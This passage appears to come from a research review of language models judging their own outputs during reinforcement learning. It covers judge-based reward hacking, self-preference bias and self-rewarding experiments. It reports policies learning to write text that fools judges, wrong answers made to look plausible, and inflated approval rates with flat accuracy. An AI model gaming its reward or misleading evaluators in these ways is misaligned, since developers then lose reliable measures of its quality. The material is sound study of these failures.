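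Longer reasoning helped. The researchers trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning that averaged 43 tokens, 200 tokens and 982 tokens. Policies trained by the version with the shortest reasoning showed the worst reward hacking, and only the version with the longest reasoning reliably produced policies that scored highly with the reference. However, running a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

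The policies' scores from the reference rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers read 100 answers from one of the best-scoring policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Its scores had jumped because it had learned to write text that misled the judge into treating a useless answer as correct. The reference already had instructions to look for such manipulation, but it still missed the pattern after the researchers rewrote them several times.

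The same answers also fooled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0, GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6%. That is higher than the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2, a model more than a hundred times larger, although the test conditions may have differed. Another Llama policy, trained by a judge that compared answers in pairs, also learned to mislead the judge. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, nearly level with OpenAI's o3.

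Liu and colleagues describe reasoning judges as more effective, which is true if the goal is a high score from the reference. For users, the result was still reward hacking, and the reference failed to detect it. Training with a direct judge also failed, but at least the reference could detect that failure.

### Reconciling the two studies

The studies agree more than their main findings suggest. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov trained their reasoning judges for stories only with rewards for correct verdicts. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges that way, those judges also led to reward hacking. Their successful judges had also been trained to imitate the reference's reasoning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov could not have added this step, because their reference produced no reasoning.

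Rewarding only the verdict can make a judge's reasoning worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models often pick the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique. In mathematics, a correct answer with faulty reasoning is rare, because a lucky guess among many possible answers is unlikely.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Alibaba, measured how this affects a judge. They used a dataset in which people had explained their preferences, split each explanation into separate points, and calculated the share of those points that a judge's own reasons matched.

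In one case, a user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both picked the right answer. o3-mini praised the answer for a heading that described the ads as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were. o3 checked the lengths and found that the other answer's ads were too long. A test that scores only verdicts would mark both models correct, but a policy could get o3-mini's approval just by adding the heading.

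Rewarding a judge only for its verdict during training lowered the match between its reasons and human reasons from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking the evidence takes effort and added little reward, so the judge learned to do less of it.

Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons, so that a judge had to get both right. The match with human reasons rose to 37%. On Arena-Hard 2.0, a policy trained with this judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% when the judge was rewarded for verdicts alone. On the hard prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference within the margin of error. A judge rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them, so the reward still had to include the verdict. As in the tests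 of URPO and SERL, a language model graded the policies.

The choice of reference may explain the rest of the disagreement. The reference for stories was a direct judge, and direct judges did best. In the other study, the reference was GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning model, and the judges that had copied its reasoning did best. The best judges in each study resembled the reference and may have shared its preferences and blind spots. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* raises this possibility for its own results but does not test it. It also fits the GPT-OSS-120B study well, because a policy that learned to fool the small reasoning judges could also fool the large model they had imitated.

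A check with a different judge left the result for stories in doubt. Qwen3-235B compared 80 pairs of stories from the best stage of each run, and the policies trained with direct judges won 42, about half. They won 17 of 40 when the training judges had 4 billion parameters and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. Highly rated policies could also write repetitive stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the direct judge opened with the same line.

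The reasoning judge for stories may have done worse than the direct judge because the two were trained by different methods, not because it reasoned. Before either 4B judge was trained, the policy that learned from the reasoning judge peaked 66 points higher than the one that learned from the direct judge. Training the judges raised the policy's peak by 261 points with the reasoning judge and by 485 points with the direct judge.

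### What this means for a policy that judges itself

DeepSeek-V4 is a reasoning judge trained with reinforcement learning. If DeepSeek rewarded only its verdicts, then of the judges tested, V4 is most like those trained with GRPO alone, which did poorly in both studies. V4 is far more capable than those judges, but the experiments give no reason to assume that its reasoning protects it from reward hacking.

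A developer whose policy is already its strongest model also cannot train a judge to imitate a stronger judge's reasoning. It would have to reward the reasoning another way, such as by comparing it with human critiques or, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does for proofs, checking whether the reported faults exist. Without such training, a judge may do little to improve the policy. When Liu and colleagues used an ordinary Qwen3-4B as the reasoning judge, its scores rose quickly, but the reference's scores improved only a little.

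A model that judges itself also can't use a judge larger than itself. In the experiments on stories, a 4B policy reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a 4B direct judge and 1,719 with a 14B direct judge. At that gap, the policy trained with the larger judge would be expected to win 79% of comparisons against the other. This limit matters mainly for smaller models, because a company training its largest model has no larger judge to use.

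Both studies used frozen judges, so neither shows how a judge would behave if it kept training alongside the policy. Such a judge could learn to reject a new trick if someone labels examples of it. With a separate judge, a developer can try several versions and keep the one that trains the best policy, such as the one from step 250 rather than step 300. But when the policy and the judge share weights, the developer can't stop training one without stopping the other.

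## Whether models favour their own outputs

When a policy judges itself, it may overrate its answers because it wrote them, or because they resemble what it would have written. Researchers usually look for this self-preference by having a judge compare its own answer with another model's. If the judge picks its own answer 80% of the time, its answers may be better that often, so measuring the bias requires a separate measure of quality, such as human votes, an answer key or other judges. The result depends a good deal on which of these the researchers use.

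### Familiar wording and recognized authorship

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' judgements with votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. GPT-4 agreed with the voter 94.5% of the time when the voter had preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when the voter had preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models tested. Three of the eight agreed with the voter more often when the voter had preferred the other model's answer. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 gave only a list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own.

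The gap may overstate the bias. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so some of the votes for its rivals were probably careless, and a good judge would disagree with those.

The researchers suspected that judges favour familiar wording. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. But they couldn't get perplexity figures for GPT-4, the model with the largest bias.

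In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) looked at another possible cause, that models recognize their own text. They used news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

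The researchers acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also gave the judges the name of each summary's author and then swapped the names. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name, but only on one of the two sets of articles.

### The author or the error

Neither study could fully separate bias from differences in quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used math problems, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. The comparison was limited to pairs in which only one answer was right. When the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own solution to a math problem, that solution was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still chose it 86% of the time.

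Both figures can be true because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one in a pair. Suppose its answer is right in 240 pairs and wrong in 10. If it picks its own answer in all 240 and in 9 of the 10, then 240 of those 249 choices, or about 96%, are correct.

Even the 86% doesn't prove that the judge favors itself. A judge that shares the writer's mistake might approve any solution containing that mistake, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly or less well than a competitor, replaced its answer with another model's similarly poor answer, and had it judge again. If a judge gives its own wrong answer a 50% chance of being the better one and gives another model's wrong answer 45%, only the extra 5 percentage points count as self-preference.

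The team applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. It accounted for 89.6% of the bias that the original methods measured. On the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues, the effect reversed. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to favour their own inferior summaries than to favour other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 was used to determine which summaries were inferior.

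Some self-preference remained after the control, especially in larger models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers by 23.3 points more than other models' wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.3 points. The control may remove too much, because models trained on similar data often write alike. Subtracting a judge's preference for another model's text therefore also subtracts part of any preference for familiar wording.

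### Stronger judges are not always fairer

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. From this they subtracted a baseline: how often the model chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

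The table shows five of the models, with accuracy measured on pairs whose scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Accuracy on clearly unequal pairs | Chose its own answer twice | Baseline | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 87% | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82% | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
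| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight models favoured their own outputs, nine favoured other models' outputs and three were close to neutral. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its accuracy as a judge reliably predicted the bias. Of the 13 models that chose correctly in at least 80% of the pairs where one answer was clearly better, six were substantially biased towards their own. The two DeepSeek models had the same accuracy but very different biases, so a developer can't assume that a new version will be as neutral as the last.

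However, the pairs were only roughly equal in quality. In a check focused on close cases, three human experts agreed with the automatic labels of "equal" or "unequal" 79.8% of the time. Some of the apparent bias may therefore be a real difference in quality that the two scoring models missed.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 judges for bias when grading with rubrics, which might seem to leave less room for it because each criterion gets a plain yes or no. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed the failures of unrelated models. An unbiased judge has a ratio of 1, while a judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5.

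On simple rules such as "no commas", most ratios were a little above 1, and few were statistically significant. On programming tasks, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass a test, GPT-5's ratio was 20. It was also the most accurate judge, at 97%, but its few mistakes were concentrated in its judgments of its own code. GPT-5's ratio for code by GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, was nearly 12, which suggests that shared mistakes or a shared style contributed a lot to these high ratios.

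A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15, still far above 1.

They then tested the judges on medical conversations, where the rubrics require more interpretation, and used the majority vote of five models as the reference. After they corrected for each judge's overall strictness, GPT-5 gave its own answers about 4 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own nearly 11. The Llama judges tended to grade their own answers more harshly.

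In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues tested eight newer models and found self-preference in all of them. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it. The effect ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

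This method separates bias from quality better than a win rate does. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals', but the panel also ranked Opus first, and its bias was only 0.97 positions. The two Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but higher than the other judges ranked them.

Removing the rubric left the average bias almost unchanged, at 1.26 positions on a sample of 100 questions. Naming the author of each answer slightly reduced it, from 1.24 to 1.15 on a sample of 200. The models therefore didn't need names to favor their own answers. They may have written the kind of answer they reward as judges, such as one with more detail. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't clear whether the models or their rivals were closer to medical opinion.

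### Labels and shared tastes

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each made 30 sets of 20 story elements, such as events or characters, chosen from a list of 200. The models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the elements were already written, a judge couldn't recognize its own phrasing, but the models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a set about half the time.

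Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores than other models' sets. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also scored its sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the average bias was 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With those two included, the same analysis estimated a bias of 0.18 points, but this was no longer statistically significant when the researchers let the bias vary from judge to judge.

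The researchers then labeled sets of similar quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Sets labeled as the model's own scored 0.43 points higher, and the true author made no difference. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility. Labels can therefore create a bias that the text alone does not. DeepSeekMath-V2 found that a model tends to approve a proof it has just written in the same response. The same bias may contribute to this, since the authorship is obvious, but the model may also simply be repeating its mistakes.

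Models may also prefer text written by any model, not just their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models described the same products, research papers and films, and each then chose between a model's description and a person's. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

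Żatuchin tested whether a model favoured its own text more than this shared taste would predict. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. The experiment had a 97% chance of detecting an extra preference of 5 points but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses running a company whose business depends partly on whether models share the same taste.

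These results conflict less than they seem to. There is little good evidence that judges score their own answers much higher just because they wrote them, when they aren't told who the author is. There is better evidence that many judges overrate the kinds of answers they tend to write, including wrong ones. This second bias matters more for self-judging, because the reward can mislead the policy whether or not the judge recognizes its own work.

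### What reduces the bias

Of the remedies for self-preference, having the judge reason first has the most contradictory evidence. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to favor their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for difficult questions, found that reasoning helped some judges but made Qwen models more biased. In the tests with simple rules, reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. The uncertainty was large, but reasoning may have helped the model catch other models' failures more than its own.

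Yang and colleagues had more success when they split the judgment into parts. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen most often won. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% across four models, though more than half of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Asking the same models to explain their reasoning sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

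Another approach is to hide differences in style by rewriting both answers in one style. According to Żatuchin, this cut self-preference in *Beyond the Surface* (2025) by a third to a half. The paper reports that both an answer's style and the judge's own training affect self-preference.

Adding judges from other companies also helps. A majority vote of five models reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to about 4. During training, though, this would require running four more models, which removes much of the convenience of self-judging. The judges can also still make the same errors.

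### Why an equal bonus cancels in GRPO

None of these studies used its judges to train a policy. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but leave the question to future work. The argument below is derived from GRPO's formula and is not a finding from any of the papers.

In ordinary GRPO, the same policy writes every answer in a group. If the judge adds the same bonus b to every score, the group's mean also rises by b and its standard deviation s stays the same. For an answer with a reward of r in a group with a mean of r̄, the advantage is

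(r + b − (r̄ + b)) / s = (r − r̄) / s

Any bonus a model gives its own answers cancels out in methods that compare answers in pairs, such as Kimi K2's and SERL's, because the same model wrote both answers.

The table shows when this fails. An unbiased judge would score answers A, B, C and D at 8, 7, 5 and 4 out of 10.

| Judge's bias | Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages for A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
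| None | 8, 7, 5, 4 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 2 extra points for every answer | 10, 9, 7, 6 | +1.26, +0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |
| 5 extra points for every answer, but no score above 10 | 10, 10, 10, 9 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 2 extra points for B and D, when another model wrote A and C | 8, 9, 5, 6 | +0.63, +1.26, −1.26, −0.63 |
| 2 extra points for B and C, which use the policy's typical wording | 8, 9, 7, 4 | +0.53, +1.07, 0.00, −1.60 |
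| 5 extra points for D, because the judge misses its error | 8, 7, 5, 9 | +0.51, −0.17, −1.52, +1.18 |

In the third row, the upper limit of the scale causes training to reinforce C as strongly as A, when it should make C less likely. With one more point of bonus, all four answers would score 10 and the policy would learn nothing from them. Meta-Rewarding came close to this when its judge's average score rose above 4.7 out of 5. Pass-or-fail rubrics have the same problem, since an answer can't do better than pass every criterion. If a label such as "your own answer" raised every score equally, it would therefore do little harm in the middle of the scale but could erase real differences near the top.

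In the fourth row, the group mixes answers from two models, as a developer might do to let the policy learn from a stronger model. Here the judge's bonus puts the policy's own B ahead of the better answer A, so the policy learns less from the stronger model. A judge that favours other models, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, would cause the opposite error.

Using another model from the same family as the judge may not prevent favouritism. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges that never scored their own outputs, and Żatuchin estimates that they still favoured models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

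The outcomes in the last two rows can occur even when the policy writes every answer. If the judge scores familiar wording higher, as Wataoka and colleagues suggest, B overtakes A because it sounds more typical of the policy. Training then makes that wording more likely. When the judge shares the policy's weights, the wording also becomes more familiar to the judge, so the bias can reinforce itself and make the answers less varied. A frozen copy used as the judge would instead keep favoring the policy's original wording, which would discourage even changes that improve the answers.

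The bonus for familiar wording doesn't have to be large, because GRPO magnifies small differences when the answers are about equally good.

The policy's characteristic errors are probably more dangerous. In the last row, D goes from the worst answer to the best because the judge accepts the policy's false step or wrong fact. Roytburg and colleagues designed their control to set aside errors that a judge would accept from any author, leaving only its preference for its own text. In a GRPO group, where all the answers have the same author, a uniform preference for that author cancels, but a preference for a wrong answer over a right one does not. The 89.6% that the control accounted for may therefore do more harm in training than the 10.4% that remained.

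The published measurements compare a model with other models, so they don't show how much the bonus a model gives its own outputs varies among its answers to the same prompt. A developer could measure this on problems with known answers. The model would write 16 solutions to each problem and rate them without the answer key, and the developer would check whether the wrong solutions it rated highest were also the ones it wrote most often.

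## What happens when a model trains on its own verdicts without an outside check

Researchers can also use problems with known answers to test what a model learns from its own verdicts. They hide the answers during training, let the model reward itself, and then use the answers to measure how much it actually improved. The results range from real progress to a model that approved nearly everything it wrote even though four out of five of its answers were wrong.

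### Puzzles and integrals

The most favorable result comes from Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) at Tufa Labs, an AI research company. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, since renamed *RLSR*, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B on tasks in which checking an answer is easier than finding one. One was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make a target number from a few given ones. It takes some searching to make 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7, but anyone can confirm that 7 × 3 − 2 is 19.

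A frozen copy of the starting model marked each answer correct or incorrect, without an answer key. It saw only the text between the answer tags, so comments elsewhere in the response couldn't affect its verdict. With three of the four judging prompts tested, the policy learned to get wrong answers accepted, and its rewards rose more than its true results. The policy never learned to exploit the fourth and most explicit prompt during training, and it improved by about 20% over the starting model, as much as it did when a program checked the answers.

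This success still depended on an outside check. The researchers repeatedly revised the prompt to reduce false positives, and they used a program to see which versions the policy had learned to exploit. On a task that no program can check, a developer could not have told which of the four prompts to trust.

The team then tested simple integrals. The frozen judge rejected about 10% of right answers and accepted about 10% of wrong ones, but the policy still improved. In the most ambitious experiment, Qwen wrote its own practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions. Its score on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, reached 43%, which the researchers report as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the difference is a fifth of a problem. Qwen's progress then leveled off, probably because the judge never improved.

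A judge doesn't have to be better than the policy at solving the problems. With GPT-4o as the judge, a stronger version of Qwen rose from 50% to 67%. This shows how much an easy check can make up for a judge's limits, although Qwen wasn't judging itself.

When a model writes its own training problems, their quality can also decline. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Questioning the Questions* that invalid questions became more common with each round of such training. Keeping only questions on which the model's answers agreed raised the share of invalid ones further. The model also repeated mathematical questions in different words, and filters based on wording missed the repeats.

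### Approval without accuracy

School math problems are harder to check than Countdown answers because a judge usually has to work through the problem again. *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, by Chenyu Zhou of the Institute of Science Tokyo, tested self-judging on GSM8K, mostly with Qwen3-4B. The model had to return a final answer and a short explanation, with its longer reasoning switched off. This setup deliberately kept accuracy near 20% so that there were plenty of wrong answers for the judge to catch or miss.

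In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored them from 0 to 1. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted. DPO then trained the model on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou measured the results on 1,319 other questions, using an answer key withheld from both the policy and the judge.

The model's pass rate, the share of its answers that it accepted, rose from 71.6% to 93.8%. Its accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

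The pass rate has two parts, one from right answers and one from wrong ones:

pass rate = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Before training, 20.9% of the policy's answers were right. The judge accepted 96.4% of the right answers (the true-positive rate) and 65.1% of the wrong ones (the false-positive rate), for an overall pass rate of 71.6%. Out of 1,000 answers, it would have accepted about 201 right ones and 515 wrong ones, so most of what it approved was wrong from the start. Because the judge already accepted nearly every right answer, the pass rate could rise much further only if the policy solved more problems or the judge accepted more of its errors. In one of three runs, the false-positive rate rose to 90.6%.

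The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't be larger than 1 − accuracy, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. With a starting accuracy of 0.209, the limit is 0.791, and the observed gap was 0.735. Zhou calls this limit falsifiable, but it follows mostly from arithmetic. The experiment showed that the gap came close to the limit.

The bound is also visible when there is less to exploit. When Qwen3-4B was allowed to reason in writing, its starting accuracy on a related set of problems was 83.6%, and the gap after training was only 0.086. The gap was small because the policy made few mistakes, even though the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

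Selecting answers by a model's own verdicts can widen the gap between its approval rate and its accuracy even when the model reasons at length, because it still makes many mistakes on harder tasks. Before any training, Qwen3-1.7B wrote correct programs for about 30% of recent programming problems with reasoning switched on, but the rate at which it approved its own programs was 27.5 points higher than its accuracy. Zhou then had it write 16 programs for each problem and pick the one it judged best. The gap grew to 58.8 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests barely moved, from 27% to 29%.

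To find out whether the judge or the training algorithm had inflated the pass rate, Zhou repeated the GSM8K training but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The judge's pass rate stayed about the same and accuracy rose by 3 points. In the matching run with rewards from the judge, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. This is good evidence that the judge's rewards caused the inflation. It is weaker evidence that a model can't learn mathematics by judging itself, since two short rounds of training improved accuracy very little even with the answer key.

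With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, only three of five runs inflated the pass rate, even though all five started from the same model.

### Errors that fool other judges

The same model wrote and judged the answers, so training could have made the judge more lenient instead of making the errors more convincing. To check, Zhou gave the answers to the judge as it was before training. On a smaller sample, this frozen judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from the first round and 89% from the second, so the answers themselves had changed. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than before and neatly set out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

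Other models also accepted wrong answers. The table shows the share each judge accepted in one of the three runs. The panel accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accepted it.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the same model as the policy | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
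| Panel of three | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The panel accepted the smallest share of wrong answers in this run; its average across all three runs was 65%. Only Qwen3-4B had supplied rewards, so the policy couldn't have learned weaknesses specific to Llama or Gemma. Self-preference can't explain Llama's and Gemma's verdicts either, because neither model had written the answers.

If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 of the wrong answers, or 47%. It accepted 55%, because the judges tended to miss the same errors. A reward for consistency, such as SERL's, would have been unreliable on these answers for the same reason.

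Training against the whole panel raised the panel's false-positive rate from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the rewards, also rose, from 56% to 85%. Zhou explains this by assuming that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. A policy trained to satisfy three such judges learns to write errors that look plausible to all of them, and probably to a fourth.

### Answering before judging

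Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject an answer when in doubt, still left a false-positive rate of 71.9%. Making it write down its own answer first, and accept the policy's answer only if the two matched, reduced the rate to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was in the prompt throughout.

Suppose the question is how many pencils Tom has left after buying four boxes of six and giving away five. The policy writes that 4 × 6 = 24 and 24 − 5 = 18. A judge that follows these steps may accept the wrong subtraction, but if it has already written "My answer: 19", it has to reject 18.

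Under this rule, an independent judge accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The judge that was merely told to recompute had a false-positive rate ten times that limit, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its calculation.

In a stricter version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Zhou used the judge's verdicts as the reward and repeated the training three times. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the new reward prevented the inflation without making the policy better at math.

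However, the experiment was unusually favorable to this remedy, because Qwen3-4B got about 20% of the problems right in the restricted answer format but 93% when it solved them as a judge. Ordinarily the judge is no better at the problems than the policy is, which makes the remedy less reliable. On the programming problems, making the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points with Qwen3-8B as the judge, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 points with Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

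The remedy also requires questions with a definite answer, because it depends on testing whether two answers are the same. Two good condolence letters may not share a single sentence, so a mismatch between the judge's letter and the policy's doesn't show whether either one is good. The judge would have to decide which letter is better, and would again reward whatever looks convincing.

Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work. A rubric written in advance would stop the judge from choosing criteria to suit the answer, but the judge could still wrongly decide that the answer meets them.

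### Looking for evidence in the input

Some questions come with evidence but have no answer that a program could check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to interpret people's feelings, intentions, humor and preferences from video and text. None of the methods they compared used human labels to compute rewards. In one, the policy judged its own answers. In their own method, RLCE, a frozen copy of the starting model first looked for evidence.

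If "Nice job" could be praise or sarcasm, RLCE has the frozen copy write tests to tell the two readings apart, such as whether the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The copy then checks each test against the clip. An answer's score is the share of tests supporting it that hold, minus the share of tests against it that hold. If three of four supporting tests hold and one of four opposing tests does, the score is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. Every answer in the group that matches the top-scoring one gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

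| | Before training | Policy judges its own answers | RLCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions (IntentQA) | 55.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Sentiment (MOSEI) | 64.9 | 67.4 | 70.9 |
| Humor (UR-FUNNY) | 63.1 | 60.4 | 69.5 |
| Preferences (PrefEval) | 44.7 | 46.7 | 75.4 |

Plain self-judging slightly raised scores on three tests and lowered them on the fourth. The outcome was much milder than on GSM8K, but a developer without labeled test questions couldn't have told which of the four skills had declined.

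RLCE did better on all four without a stronger model or any labels. It succeeded at least in part because each verdict depended on several specific claims about the clip, so a few mistaken ones could be outvoted. The frozen copy also abstained when the clip didn't settle a test. This suggests that a judge doesn't always need an answer key if it can check the answer against something else, such as the clip. A judge grading a short story has much less to check it against.

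### When the judge changes along with the policy

In the GSM8K experiment, testing with a frozen judge showed that the answers had become more convincing, but not how much harm a changing judge adds. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, separated the two effects in a model that both creates and interprets images. The model judges an image by how strongly it favors "Yes" as the answer to whether the image fits the prompt. It writes no reasons, but the policy and the judge can share weights, as in a language model.

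Chen and Pan trained the model five times with a frozen judge and five times with one that shared the policy's changing weights. They never rewarded the judging itself, so any change in the shared judge was a side effect of learning to make images.

| | Frozen judge | Judge with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Change on GenEval | −7.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Change on DPG-Bench | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
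| Judge's accuracy in ranking a good image above a bad one, on a fixed set | 81.2% throughout | 81.2%, falling to 63.0% |

GenEval and DPG-Bench test whether images match their prompts. In both cases, the model's own scores rose while quality as measured by outside models fell. The images still looked fine, but they matched the prompts less closely. For example, a white truck became a van. The last row shows that the shared judge itself got worse, since the images it ranked never changed. Random guessing would score 50%.

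Freezing the judge prevented only 1.8 points of the 9.4-point drop on GenEval. Most of the drop came from images that exploited weaknesses the judge had from the start.

Freezing the judge also made its scores agree less with those of the outside models as the policy changed, with the correlation falling from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan tried updating the judge between rounds, using its own verdicts on the policy's latest images as labels. Agreement recovered briefly after each update, but its peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. The new images did not prevent this decline while the labels still came from the judge that needed correcting.

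Their remedy updates the judge along with the policy for 250 steps, freezes it, and then has outside models score a small share of the images. These are mainly images that the policy's current weights rate much higher than the frozen judge does. With outside scores for one image in 16, the method did better on both benchmarks than training in which an outside judge scored every image.

### Sixty runs with no criteria at all

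The judges described so far were given a question to answer, such as whether a solution was correct, but Zhong (2026) removed even that. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes training Qwen3.5-2B on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, its welfare, AI risk and moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9, and GRPO used that number directly.

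In half of the 60 runs, the model was simply asked to rate its response. In the other half, it was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself, and was then asked, "What reward do you want to give yourself from 0 to 9?" The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number, so training never directly encouraged high ratings.

All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. Some claimed humanlike feelings, and some professed love for the universe. One kind sounded like a party loyalist, and another wrote strings of hyphenated words. In the clearest case of reward hacking, at least one model had learned to announce that its answer was "a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The starting model had always identified itself as Qwen, but the trained models gave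 names including Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, and a judge that shares the policy's weights can come to favor whichever style scores higher. This may explain the spread, though Zhong didn't test it. The untrained model already tended to rate its own answers highly. It gave a single number in only 71 of 248 attempts, but 42 of those were 9s.

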